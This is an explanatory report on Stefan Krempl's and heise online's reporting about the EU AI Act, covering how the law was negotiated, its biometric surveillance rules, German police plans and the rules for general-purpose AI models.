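# Stefan Krempl's reporting on the EU AI Act for heise online

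## Who Stefan Krempl is, and how the 2021 proposal for an AI law was reported

Stefan Krempl, born in 1969, is a German journalist who covers digital policy for the news site heise online and the computer magazine c't. His subjects include the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024 after three years of negotiation.

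Krempl came to AI law from media criticism. KrimDok's *Krempl, Stefan 1969-*, a criminology library catalogue record at the University of Tübingen, describes a freelance author with a diploma in communication who concentrates on the political and legal side of the internet and information technology. It lists two works on war and the media. One, subtitled "a contribution to critical media analysis", uses the Kosovo war as its example. The other, *Krieg und Internet*, is about whether the internet is a way out of propaganda, according to its subtitle. Open Library's *Stefan Krempl* (2008) adds a book on Silvio Berlusconi and the entanglement of politics, media, business and advertising, a book on open innovation, and a book on personal fabricators, machines that would do for making objects what the personal computer did for computing.

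The war books are about what happens to journalism when the people who hold the information also want something from the public. This has some bearing on how to read coverage of EU legislation. The case is much milder, but reporters depend on leaked drafts, position papers and press releases, mostly from people who want the text changed.

heise online belongs to a German publishing group whose other products include telephone directories. In a company history archived in 2010, Heise dates its first web server to 1994 and counts it among the first thousand in the world. The site draws on the staff of several magazines, c't among them. c't itself comes out every two weeks; in 2018 Physik Journal (2018) put its team at about 70 people and its readership at about 235,000. For the website, the media data that heise online publishes for advertisers give 31.6 million visits, without stating the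 period, and 388,000 "decision makers". A publisher selling advertising space has every reason to present its audience as senior, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The general picture is plausible enough, though: many of these readers build, buy or run computer systems for a living, and for them a new EU duty on AI systems is a work matter as well as a political one.

### How the EU made the law

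Most EU laws begin with a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. Two bodies then have to agree on the same text. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, settles its position, which at this stage is called a "general approach". The elected European Parliament adopts its own amendments. Negotiators from both bodies and the Commission then meet behind closed doors, in what is called a trilogue, until they agree on a common version. Parliament and Council each vote on the result, and the law enters into force some weeks later. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without a national law to transpose it.

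Most of the dates come from Plattform Lernende Systeme (2024), a German expert network on AI, and AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission presents its proposal |
| December 2022 | The Council adopts its general approach |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 8 December 2023 | The trilogue ends in a political agreement |
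| 2 February 2024 | The member states' ambassadors approve the agreed text |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament votes for the law |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives its final approval |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |

The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), Germany's Federal Network Agency, also gives 1 August 2024 as the date the AI Act entered into force. Hardly any company had to do anything differently that day, because the Act's duties apply in stages.

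The procedure matters for judging news reports because at least four different texts were called the AI Act: the Commission's, the Council's, Parliament's and the final one. A sentence such as "the EU bans social scoring" could be right about one of them and misleading about another. Some well-known parts of the law did not exist in 2021. Parliament pushed through the duty to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights only during the negotiations, as AK Europa noted after the December 2023 deal, and the rules for general-purpose AI models were also added later. AK Europa also pointed out that the deal left important details open. In *EU Parliament votes on AI Act*, a press release from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch on the day of Parliament's vote, Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024) objected to "glaring loopholes" and called on the member states to close them.

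The Commission drafted its proposal in English and called it the "Artificial Intelligence Act", a title that the legal scholars Ebert and Spiecker genannt Döhmann called auspicious in *Die EU als Trendsetter weltweiter KI-Regulierung*. The official German version first used "Gesetz", the ordinary word for a national statute. German writers now mostly call the same law the "KI-Verordnung" (AI regulation), which is more accurate.

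### The risk tiers

The Commission's central idea was to regulate uses of AI according to the harm they can do. It usually explains this with four tiers.

The highest risk category covers practices with an unacceptable risk, which the law forbids. The standard example is social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour and treats those with low scores worse in unrelated matters. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited practices under the draft AI Act* lists four bans in the 2021 draft. Two covered manipulation, either by subliminal techniques or by exploiting the weaknesses of groups such as children. The third covered social scoring, and the fourth covered live remote biometric identification by the police in public places, for which the Commission included exceptions.

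High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are legal only if they meet a list of requirements. AI can qualify as high-risk in two ways. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the law, AI that serves as a safety component in a product such as a medical device is high-risk if the product already needs an outside inspection under other EU rules. AI can also qualify through its use in a listed sensitive field, such as education, employment, credit, policing, migration or the courts. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, keep logs and make sure a human can oversee it.

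Below that is what the Commission calls limited risk, where the duty is mainly transparency. A chatbot, for example, must tell people they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as spam filters, counts as minimal risk, and the AI Act adds no substantive duties for it.

The tiers are a simplification, since a chatbot that also decides who gets a loan would fall under both the transparency duty and the high-risk duties. Which systems counted as high-risk was also disputed until the end. In the 2021 version, a system was high-risk if its purpose was on the list. A proposal to exempt listed systems that met certain criteria came up during the negotiations. AK Europa rejected it because criteria that need interpretation leave both consumers and users of AI unsure where they stand, and it named credit scoring and the pricing of an individual's insurance as uses that are risky in every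 case. The counterargument is that a list without exemptions also covers trivial tools, such as a program that only sorts applications by date. Both points are fair, and much of the later debate was about whether uncertainty or overly broad rules would be worse.

### April 2021

The press reported on the proposal about a week before the Commission presented it. On 15 April, Science|Business' *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don’t comply* (2021) described a leaked draft. It led with a planned ban on using AI to track people and rank their behaviour, and with fines of up to 4% of a company's turnover. It also reported that high-risk uses would require prior authorisation and that systems built exclusively for military purposes would be exempt.

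Six days later, several of these points were out of date. The European Commission's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2021), the German text of the official proposal, set a top fine of 6% of worldwide turnover or 30 million euros, whichever was higher. It replaced the general ban on tracking people with a narrower ban on live biometric identification by the police. The proposal also required less than "prior authorisation" suggests. For most systems on the high-risk list, the provider was to check for itself whether the system met the requirements and then declare that it did, without needing an authority's approval first.

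The leak was still worth reporting. Science|Business wrote plainly that the rules could change, and the leak had an effect. According to MLex's *EU plan for AI regulatory framework unveiled to chorus of concerns* (2021), 40 members of the European Parliament from several parties responded within days by asking the Commission to ban remote biometric identification in public spaces outright. They also protested against an exemption for surveillance. But anyone who checks an article from that week for accuracy has to know which of the two documents its author used.

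News outlets emphasised different parts of the proposal on 21 April. MLex, a news service for people who follow regulation professionally, opened with the makers and users of high-risk tools, gave facial recognition as its example, and then turned to the critics. *EU unveils AI rules, seeking global standards* (2021), by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), put the competition with China and the United States first. That was closer to the Commission's own account. Margrethe Vestager, the vice-president who presented the plan with the internal market commissioner Thierry Breton, wanted Europe to become a "global centre for trustworthy artificial intelligence", in the words quoted by Taylor Wessing. Both choices were reasonable, but DW's readers would have come away thinking mainly about industrial policy, and MLex's about compliance and cameras.

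These accounts from other newsrooms provide context for heise's reporting on the AI Act, but they are not evidence of how Krempl covered the proposal that April.

Most of the critics who responded quickly wanted stricter rules. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, acknowledged in *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* that the Commission had recognised some of the dangers, but complained that it had left most biometric mass surveillance legal. The Greens/EFA group in Parliament, whose two contacts on the subject included the German member Patrick Breyer, called the planned procedural requirements "a mere smokescreen". Dieter Kugelmann, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate, wanted loopholes for facial recognition software closed. He said in his press release, *EU-Vorschlag zu Künstlicher Intelligenz muss aus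 Datenschutz-Perspektive durchleuchtet werden* (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, 2021), that the regulation would affect the state directly.

The most formal criticism did not come until June, in EDPB and EDPS's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme 5/2021* (2021). The EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, and the EDPS, the supervisor responsible for the EU's own institutions, welcomed the Commission's decision to legislate but asked for much wider bans. The 2021 proposal forbade social scoring only by or on behalf of public authorities, and they wanted it forbidden for companies as well. The final AI Act also covers private scoring.

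A poll cited by the Greens/EFA group shows how easily a critic's material can lead to an error in a news report. In March 2021, YouGov asked people in ten EU countries about facial recognition in public spaces. The group said that a majority of Europeans oppose it, but the 55% it relied on excluded undecided respondents, and the poll did not cover the whole EU. The poll does show more opposition than support. Whether a majority of respondents were opposed depends on how many had no opinion, and a careful reporter would have included that qualification or left out the word "majority".

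For companies, the expensive part of the proposal was the high-risk tier, which Science|Business had already called broad based on the leak. The proposal's definition of AI was also broad, covering statistical methods and rule-based programs as well as machine learning, so the law could apply to a firm's software even if its own staff did not call it AI. Coverage based only on statements from civil liberties groups and data protection authorities would have missed this, even if it quoted them accurately.

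### Reports, background pieces and commentaries

Whether Krempl's coverage leans to one side, and whether any lean reflects his own opinion, depends a good deal on the kind of article.

News reports pass on what somebody did or said, and heise online's *AI Act*, a short item about the European Data Protection Board's wish to see data protection authorities supervise AI, is typical. Its first four paragraphs set out the board's case, with quotations. The opposing view, that a different agency should do the job, gets two sentences near the end and is attributed to unnamed experts. The simple explanation for this imbalance is that the board had issued a statement that day and its opponents had not. A single report like this is very weak evidence about its author's convictions. Fifty would be better evidence if the same organisations kept prompting the reports and the same opponents kept appearing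 near the end, but even then the cause may be that some groups send out more press releases.

Long background pieces, such as those in heise's weekend series "Missing Link", reveal more about the author, who chooses the subject without depending on a press release and decides what belongs together. They also have room for both sides' full arguments, so leaving out the obvious counterargument is harder to excuse. Still, most of the opinions in them belong to the people quoted.

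A journalist gives their own judgement only in a signed commentary. The web address of a heise article often shows whether it is news or commentary. In the lecture slides on AI regulation *Regulierung von KI*, for example, Beurskens (2024) cites news items from the site's "news" section and a commentary on the AI Act from its "Meinung" (opinion) section.

In English, at least, wording is a poor clue, because many of heise's English articles are machine-assisted translations that an editor has checked. The item on the data protection board has "data protectionists" in its headline, which an English reader could take to mean supporters of tariffs, and it gives the board two different names within a few lines. It also describes the German authorities as feeling "predestined" for the supervisory role, which may be a touch of irony in the original or just the translation.

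Some copies of heise articles name no author and have only initials at the end, which may be an editor's. The initials are "(ds)" in this case and "(mack)" under heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a piece on data protection demands. This report attributes an article to Krempl only where a byline, an author page or a citation confirms that he wrote it, and otherwise credits heise online.

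## Biometric surveillance: what the law was to forbid and what it allows

The planned ban on police use of live facial recognition divided the EU's institutions more openly than any other ban in the AI Act. News reports often use "facial recognition" for several techniques that the Act treats very differently.

### What counts as remote biometric identification

Biometric data are measurements of a body or its behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. The preamble of the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), distinguishes between using such data to authenticate people, identify them, sort them into categories and recognise their emotions.

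The Act counts authentication as verification, a one-to-one comparison. A phone, for example, compares the face in front of it with the one its owner stored and unlocks if they match. AlgorithmWatch, in *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023), notes that the owner does this voluntarily and that the comparison stays on the device.

Article 3 of the Act defines a remote biometric identification system as an AI system that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. This excludes passport gates, because travellers are actively involved when they look into the camera, and cameras that only count heads, because they have no database.

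Biometric categorisation assigns people to groups, without necessarily identifying them. The Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer somebody's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* gives the example of a social media platform that guesses users' sexual orientation from photos to target advertising. Emotion recognition infers feelings or intentions, for instance from a call-centre worker's voice. The Act forbids it only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes.

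Remote identification is real-time if capture, comparison and identification all happen without significant delay. Under Article 3, short delays still count as real-time, so that nobody can avoid the ban by adding one. Anything slower is retrospective. The Act sets no limit in minutes. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of the European Parliament (MEP), criticised the unclear boundary, according to Galaxus, an online retailer's magazine.

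If police run footage from a station concourse through a database of wanted people every ten minutes, they are monitoring the station continuously with a short delay, and it would be strange to call that retrospective.

It is harder to tell whether a search is live or retrospective when somebody snatches a bag at 9:00 and an officer searches the recording for the thief's face at 9:10. The officer is investigating one past event and looking for one person, as in ordinary detective work, but the thief may still be on the platform, where the police could stop the wrong person a minute later. According to *Recital 32* of the Act, live use carries heightened risks because its effects are immediate and there is little opportunity to check or correct a match. By that reasoning, the search is live as long as the thief is probably still in the station, though a court could read Article 3 differently.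 The distinction matters because theft is not on the list of crimes for which the Act allows live searches, whereas the rules for retrospective searches cover any criminal offence.

### heise's report on the Council's position

heise online's *AI Regulation* covers the general approach that the Council adopted on 6 December 2022. It has no byline, only the initials "(olb)", so the credit goes to heise online and not to Krempl.

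According to the headline, the EU states were "in favor of biometric surveillance in public spaces". The article reports more precisely that the Council kept the Commission's ban on live identification but wanted more exceptions. The Commission had already proposed exceptions for finding crime victims and missing children, preventing an imminent terrorist attack and identifying people who had committed "serious crimes". The last exception was broader than that phrase suggests. In the 2021 proposal, it covered offences on the European arrest warrant list, which includes fraud and forgery, if the maximum sentence was at least three years.

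According to heise, the Council wanted police, border, immigration and asylum authorities to be able to identify people who refuse to identify themselves during an identity check or cannot prove who they are. It also wanted prisons and border control areas not to count as public spaces, which would put them outside the ban.

heise lists identity checks among the exceptions to the live ban, so readers could easily have concluded that cameras would look for anyone who had refused to show an identity card. But a very similar passage in recital 33 of the final Act concerns an officer who uses an information system to identify somebody standing in front of them. The officer may do this against the person's will, but is not using a camera to search a crowd. The point about prisons and border areas is more accurate, as recital 19 of the final Act excludes them too.

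The article has two smaller problems. It lists social scoring under "high-risk practices", although the draft banned it outright. It also names the German government among those calling for a general ban on biometric mass surveillance, but Germany's position was narrower. Basic Thinking (2023), a technology blog, reported that the government ruled out live surveillance but not retrospective identification. Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU’s AI Act, biometrics use* described Germany as closer to Parliament's negotiators than other member states were, but called its stance "more nuanced".

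According to heise, the objectors included more than 20 civil society groups that had asked the German government to keep its coalition's promise on biometric surveillance. The open letter, AlgorithmWatch's *Biometrische Überwachung im öffentlich zugänglichen Raum* (2022), confirms this, with 24 groups as signatories. Patrick Breyer, then an MEP for the Pirate Party, argued that the exceptions would justify permanent scanning because the police are always looking for thousands of victims, threats and suspects. This is a good argument against a list of purposes with no other limits, but it is weaker against the draft as a whole, because the Commission's proposal already required an authorisation for each use. Much would then depend on how readily judges granted it.

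Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, commented on the AI Act in general. It saw "decisive improvements" over the Commission's version but still feared that too strong a focus on risks would slow AI development in Europe. In the article, only the Council defends the police exceptions, saying that some uses were "absolutely necessary".

### From a full ban to Article 5

Parliament took the opposite position on 14 June 2023. *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023) reported that MEPs rejected targeted exemptions. The centre-right EPP group had wanted them, and its Dutch member Jeroen Lenaers told The European Conservative that effective policing needed emergency provisions (*Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act*). Opposition to the exemptions came from the far right as well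 as the left.

Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* gives the result as 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions and presents it as support for a full ban. But MEPs were voting on Parliament's whole position, so the figures do not measure support for the ban alone. Parliament also wanted a full ban only on live use, and would have allowed searches of recordings with a court's approval.

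The member states resisted this in the trilogue. Henning published their list of demands in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* on the news site netzpolitik.org. The states wanted to treat retrospective searches as merely high-risk and to let authorities categorise people by ethnicity or religion where there was a direct link to a specific crime or threat.

*Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the December 2023 deal, announced that live biometric identification would need a judge's prior approval and serve only listed purposes. The police would use retrospective identification "strictly" to search for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime.

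Article 26(10) of the final Act omits the word "serious" and covers people suspected or convicted of any criminal offence. The police need approval from a court or an administrative authority, but they can request it up to 48 hours after starting, and they do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence. Patrick Breyer therefore correctly complained in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* that the limit to serious crimes had been dropped. According to Biometric Update, Hahn objected that retrospective searches without court approval had not been part of the deal. The press release supports her, though not conclusively, because its sentence on judicial authorisation does not distinguish between live and retrospective use. Article 26(10) still forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence,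 the threat of an offence or a missing person. It is part of the high-risk duties, which the EU postponed in 2026.

Something similar happened to the ban on biometric categorisation. Henning reported, from the first accounts of the deal, that Parliament had prevailed, and the press release lists the ban without an exception. The final *Article 5*, however, exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The more broadly courts read those words, the more of their demand the member states will have recovered.

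| Text | Live identification by police in public | Searches of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Ban with exceptions | High-risk duties |
| Council, 2022 | Ban with wider exceptions | High-risk duties |
| Parliament, 2023 | Full ban | Only with a court's approval |
| Final Act, 2024 | Ban with three exceptions | High-risk duties; approval in most cases |

The final Article 5 allows three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack; and searching for suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights. Recital 35 requires a judge or an independent authority to approve each use, in principle beforehand except in urgent cases.

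The police can use these exceptions only if their member state passes a law allowing it, and that law may be stricter than the Act. In March 2024, Humanistische Union, a German civil rights organisation, published a letter that called the exceptions far-reaching and asked the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, to use this freedom. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the same exceptions "narrow". They are narrow if the judges who authorise their use are strict, but the list of crimes is long.

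### The police case and the crowd

The case for exceptions is clearest when a child has been kidnapped, because every hour matters and the police know whom they are looking for. The legal scholar Asress Gikay argued against a complete ban in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*.

Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, made a more practical case in heise online's 2024 article *Bavaria's interior minister calls for surveillance with live facial recognition*. The state's criminal police used facial recognition in more than 4,600 cases in 2023, and about 1,200 of them produced matches with people already known to the police. According to the article, officers were comparing pictures of unknown suspects with a police database. The figures are decent evidence for retrospective searches but show very little about live cameras, which have to scan everyone who walks past.

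In an example with invented numbers, 100,000 people pass a station's cameras in a day, and the system wrongly matches 0.1% of them with someone on a wanted list, causing 100 false alarms. If the crowd also includes ten wanted people and the system finds nine of them, the police receive 109 alarms, fewer than one in ten of which are correct.

Thomas Petri, Bavaria's data protection commissioner, made a similar argument in the heise article, but his arithmetic is doubtful. He said the police would wrongly stop hundreds of people at Munich's main station even with a hit rate of 98%. A hit rate normally means the share of wanted people that a system finds, which doesn't determine how many innocent people it flags. If Petri meant that 2% of passers-by would trigger a false alarm, there would be 2,000 false alarms for every 100,000 people. heise published the claim without comment.

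Herrmann answered that officers would check each match before acting and immediately delete all other photos. Checking would help, and the Act requires two people to confirm a match, but it lets national law waive this requirement for the police where it would be disproportionate.

Better accuracy would not answer the mass-surveillance objection, because even a system that never made a mistake would have to scan every face to find one person. People who expect to be scanned may stay away from a demonstration, a danger that *Recital 32* acknowledges. Amnesty International, in *Bloc’s decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act*, called the lack of a full ban a "hugely missed opportunity".

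heise's article also gets the law slightly wrong. It says that the "final version" allows live identification to prevent "a specific and present terrorist threat". That is the formula from Parliament's December 2023 press release. The published Act also covers foreseeable attacks and other imminent threats to life, so heise made the law look stricter than it is.

### German police plans since 2024

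The coalition of SPD, Greens and FDP that took office in December 2021 had promised to go in the other direction. Its agreement, which Basic Thinking quotes, rejected biometric capture for surveillance and guaranteed a right to anonymity in public spaces and on the internet. heise's main reports on what followed also carry initials instead of a byline.

In August 2024, after a deadly knife attack in Solingen, the same coalition adopted a "security package" that would let investigators compare faces with pictures on the internet. heise online's *Facial recognition* reports that the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, accused the coalition of contradicting its own coalition agreement. The charge is fair, because although the plan involved no live cameras, a face search across the internet is hard to reconcile with a right to anonymity there. Most of the article covers the critics'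 views. The last paragraph covers those of a Christian Democratic state premier and the head of a police union, who mainly wanted other powers, such as the storage of IP addresses. As in December 2022, the article contains hardly any argument for the measure itself, but heise did not always report this way, since the Bavarian article opens with the minister's case.

The plan failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. In April 2026 a new coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD revived it. heise online's *Digital dragnet search* correctly notes one concession, that investigators would need a judge's order, while an earlier draft had required only a prosecutor's. The government also promised not to build a permanent image database. According to heise online, unnamed "experts" considered that promise a farce because nobody can search millions of images in fractions of a second without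 first building a searchable database.

That claim has better support than its wording suggests. heise online's *Digital dragnet* had already cited the Bundestag's research service for it in March, and a study for AlgorithmWatch came to the same conclusion, according to Köver (2026) in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*. This matters because Article 5 bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, the mass collection of images from the internet or surveillance cameras.

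At a Bundestag hearing in September 2026, Martina Link, vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, suggested that the police could get round this by using a company such as PimEyes instead of collecting the images themselves. Köver objects that such companies violate the AI Act too. The difficult legal question is whether a police force that only queries someone else's database is "using" a system that creates or expands one. Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP defended the drafts, saying they separate publicly accessible data from protected private communication and allow access only for a specific reason.

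A different law, Germany's Federal Police Act, allows live facial recognition. On 11 July 2026, taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) reported that the Bundestag had passed the act, which permits live recognition at railway stations in special danger situations. The report was premature because too few members had been present for a final decision, as Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police* explained. The Bundestag reached the necessary majority on 25 September, and the Bundesrat agreed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). The power also extends to airports and areas near the border, DW reported.

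A month later, a dispute arose over the older technique. Rochel (2026) reported in *Kritik an Gesichtserkennung bei Demo-Teilnehmenden* that a police officer in Baden-Württemberg who was investigating pro-Palestinian activists allegedly used facial recognition to identify uninvolved people at a demonstration as well. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group, considers that unlawful.

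## Foundation models: whether to regulate the model or its use

The Commission's 2021 proposal set rules for AI almost entirely according to its use, such as searching a station for a wanted person's face. This approach works badly for a language model that can translate contracts, write poems and rank job applicants, because its developer has no single purpose to declare.

### Models and systems

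A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, produced by training. A computer uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. People normally use a system, which combines a model with other components. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that OpenAI built on the model GPT-4. Recital 97 of the final Act makes the same distinction and gives a user interface as an example of a component that turns a model into a system.

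Stanford researchers coined the term "foundation model" in 2021 for a model that is trained on broad data and that others can use to build many applications. The final Act uses "general-purpose AI model" instead. The Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models* defines this as a model that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different systems. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release.

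A general-purpose AI system contains a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. A translation app built on GPT-4 would contain such a model without being a general-purpose system. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. The European Commission says on its AI Act help site that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and has an interface, so the rules for both models and systems apply to it.

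The drafts used these words differently:

| Text | Main term | Who would have had duties |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | None | Providers and users of systems, depending on purpose |
| Council, 2022 | General-purpose AI system | Providers, once the Commission had adopted a further act |
| Parliament, 2023 | Foundation model | Developers of all such models |
| Final Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | Developers of all such models, with more duties for those with systemic risk |

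The Council's general approach of December 2022 added a title on general-purpose AI systems, as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* records. The high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses, but only after the Commission had set out in a later act how to adapt the requirements. Providers would be exempt if, in good faith, they excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions.

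Postponing the question was defensible, since the requirements didn't fit these systems and the Council had little experience with them. But the timing was unlucky, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. The journal article *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) reports that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and that its popularity surprised EU legislators. When Muller advised a committee of the German parliament that May in *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales* (2023), proposals ranged from leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act to giving it a special status.

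Parliament chose the special status. The law firm Sidley summarizes the text in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023). Before release, developers of foundation models would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, check their training data, test the model and register it. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. These duties would have applied to developers of any size. A motion in the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* instead asked for documentation duties only for very large developers.

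### The German-French-Italian paper

By November 2023 the trilogue was moving towards a graduated scheme with stricter rules for more powerful models. Then Germany, France and Italy objected under pressure from domestic AI companies, according to Taylor Wessing (2023). The best known were Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg and Mistral in Paris.

In a short joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the three governments asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to produce a model card, a document describing what a model can do, its limits and how it performed in tests. An AI governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first.

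The news service Table.Media reported on 20 November that the three governments "only want self-commitment". That headline leaves out the compulsory model card, though the article quotes the word "mandatory". The Decoder, an AI news site, relayed from Reuters that a European authority could follow later if developers broke the code. Under the joint paper, the governance body would come at the start and sanctions might follow later. Neither inaccuracy changes the general picture. As with the 2021 proposal, these accounts do not show how Krempl covered the paper, or Parliament's model rules that June.

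The governments began by arguing that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems". Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, phrased this as "regulate the applications and not the technology". The argument has some merit. A model that is harmless when it drafts birthday speeches can do great damage when an authority uses it to decide asylum claims, and the developer may not know about either use. The trade association Bitkom concluded that developers cannot effectively assess and reduce risks from uses they cannot foresee.

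But some faults come with the model. If it has learned in training to rate women's job applications lower, every employer who builds on it may inherit the fault, and none of them can inspect the training data. Duties on business users would also do little about a person who asks a model for help building a weapon. The three governments partly conceded this, because they wanted model cards to report studies of bias and "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Those tests would be pointless if all the risk lay in how a model is used. Germany's data protection authorities sided with Parliament against self-regulation, as Table.Media reported on 30 November. They supervise the organisations that use such models, which would have had to answer for personal data in models they hadn't made.

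The governments also feared that administrative burdens would hinder innovation in Europe. Bitkom warned that regulating foundation models would drive companies and experts abroad. But if the developer doesn't test and document a model, the companies that use it in high-risk systems must try to do so with less information, and Europe has far more of these companies than developers of large models. At a briefing by the Science Media Center (2024) the following January, one expert said that compliance costs were typically no problem even for start-ups building advanced foundation models, since development is so expensive anyway, but were a considerable hurdle for small and medium-sized firms. Table.Media's opinion piece *Base model regulation in the AI Act* (2023) likewise argued that two tiers would help European start-ups and not harm Aleph Alpha.

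This makes it odd that the joint paper explicitly opposed a "two-tier approach", which would have spared most European developers the heavier duties. One possible reason is that Mistral and Aleph Alpha hoped to reach the upper tier. Another is Bitkom's objection that a model's size does not indicate its risk.

The remaining claim was that codes of conduct would be enough for the time being. The governments did not want to write "un-tested norms" into law, and in 2023 this was a serious point because there was no accepted test for whether a language model endangers democracy. Bitkom added that the technology was moving so fast that fixed rules would soon be out of date. The plan was weak on enforcement against developers who ignored the code. The EU could have set up a system of sanctions only after others had observed and reported repeated breaches of the transparency requirements, the developer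 had failed to correct them, and an impact assessment had then been carried out. This could have taken years if it had required new legislation.

DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of commerce, did not go as far as Bitkom. It wanted a moderate approach and said that the G7's code of conduct, which the three governments had proposed as a basis, should not replace transparency duties for foundation models. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that a law that left out these models would be a historic failure.

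### The December deal

The Commission answered with a compromise text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing. Negotiators then met for 37 hours, according to *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023). Journalists had to cover the result before a text was available. At a briefing on 7 December with the legal scholars Philipp Hacker and Sandra Wachter, the moderator from the Science Media Center (2023) could cite only media reports that the parties had settled the rules for foundation models.

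The deal gave all developers of general-purpose models basic duties. The final Act requires them to keep technical documentation, give companies that build on their models the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

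The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread widely through the products built on them. Developers of these models must also test them (including by red-teaming), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

A model belongs to this group by presumption if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common approximation is

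operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each parameter and each token, training takes about two operations to compute the model's prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameters.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data takes 2.4 × 10²⁵, which is above it. But the smaller model would also exceed the threshold if trained on about 17 trillion tokens. Bitkom's complaint about size therefore doesn't quite fit the final rule, which also depends on the amount of training.

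The broader complaint about the computation threshold is harder to dismiss, because better methods can produce the same abilities with less computation, and a small model specialised in biology might be more dangerous than a large general one. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission place a model below the threshold in the upper tier or change the threshold itself. It also lets the developer of a model above the threshold argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The threshold is best understood as a simple first filter, with the advantage that a developer can calculate how much computation a model will use before training is finished.

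Breton called the Act a "launchpad for EU startups and researchers". Bitkom's managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, said the next morning that the compromise went too far, especially on generative AI, and placed a heavy regulatory burden on companies (Bitkom, 2023).

### Germany's hesitation and the votes of 2024

In January 2024 it was unclear whether Germany would approve the deal. This surprised KI Bundesverband (2024), an association of German AI companies, even though it had its own doubts about the law. It criticised the Act's definition of AI but asked whether the deal's failure might do more damage, since the European elections and the formation of a new Commission could mean months of uncertainty.

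Wissing gave way on 30 January. He spoke of "an acceptable compromise" and of improvements for small and medium-sized businesses, but Reuters' *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* pointed out that he gave no details. Bertuzzi (2024), writing for the news site Euractiv, reported that Wissing retreated because his coalition partners had left him isolated, and that Berlin's decision then tipped the balance against France, which was still resisting. The two accounts are compatible, but readers who had only Wissing's statement would have thought he had won something. On 2 February the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously, according to BMWK (2024), Germany's economics ministry.

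Parliament adopted the law on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 21 May at a meeting on transport and telecommunications (Council of the EU, *Abstimmungsergebnis*, 2024).

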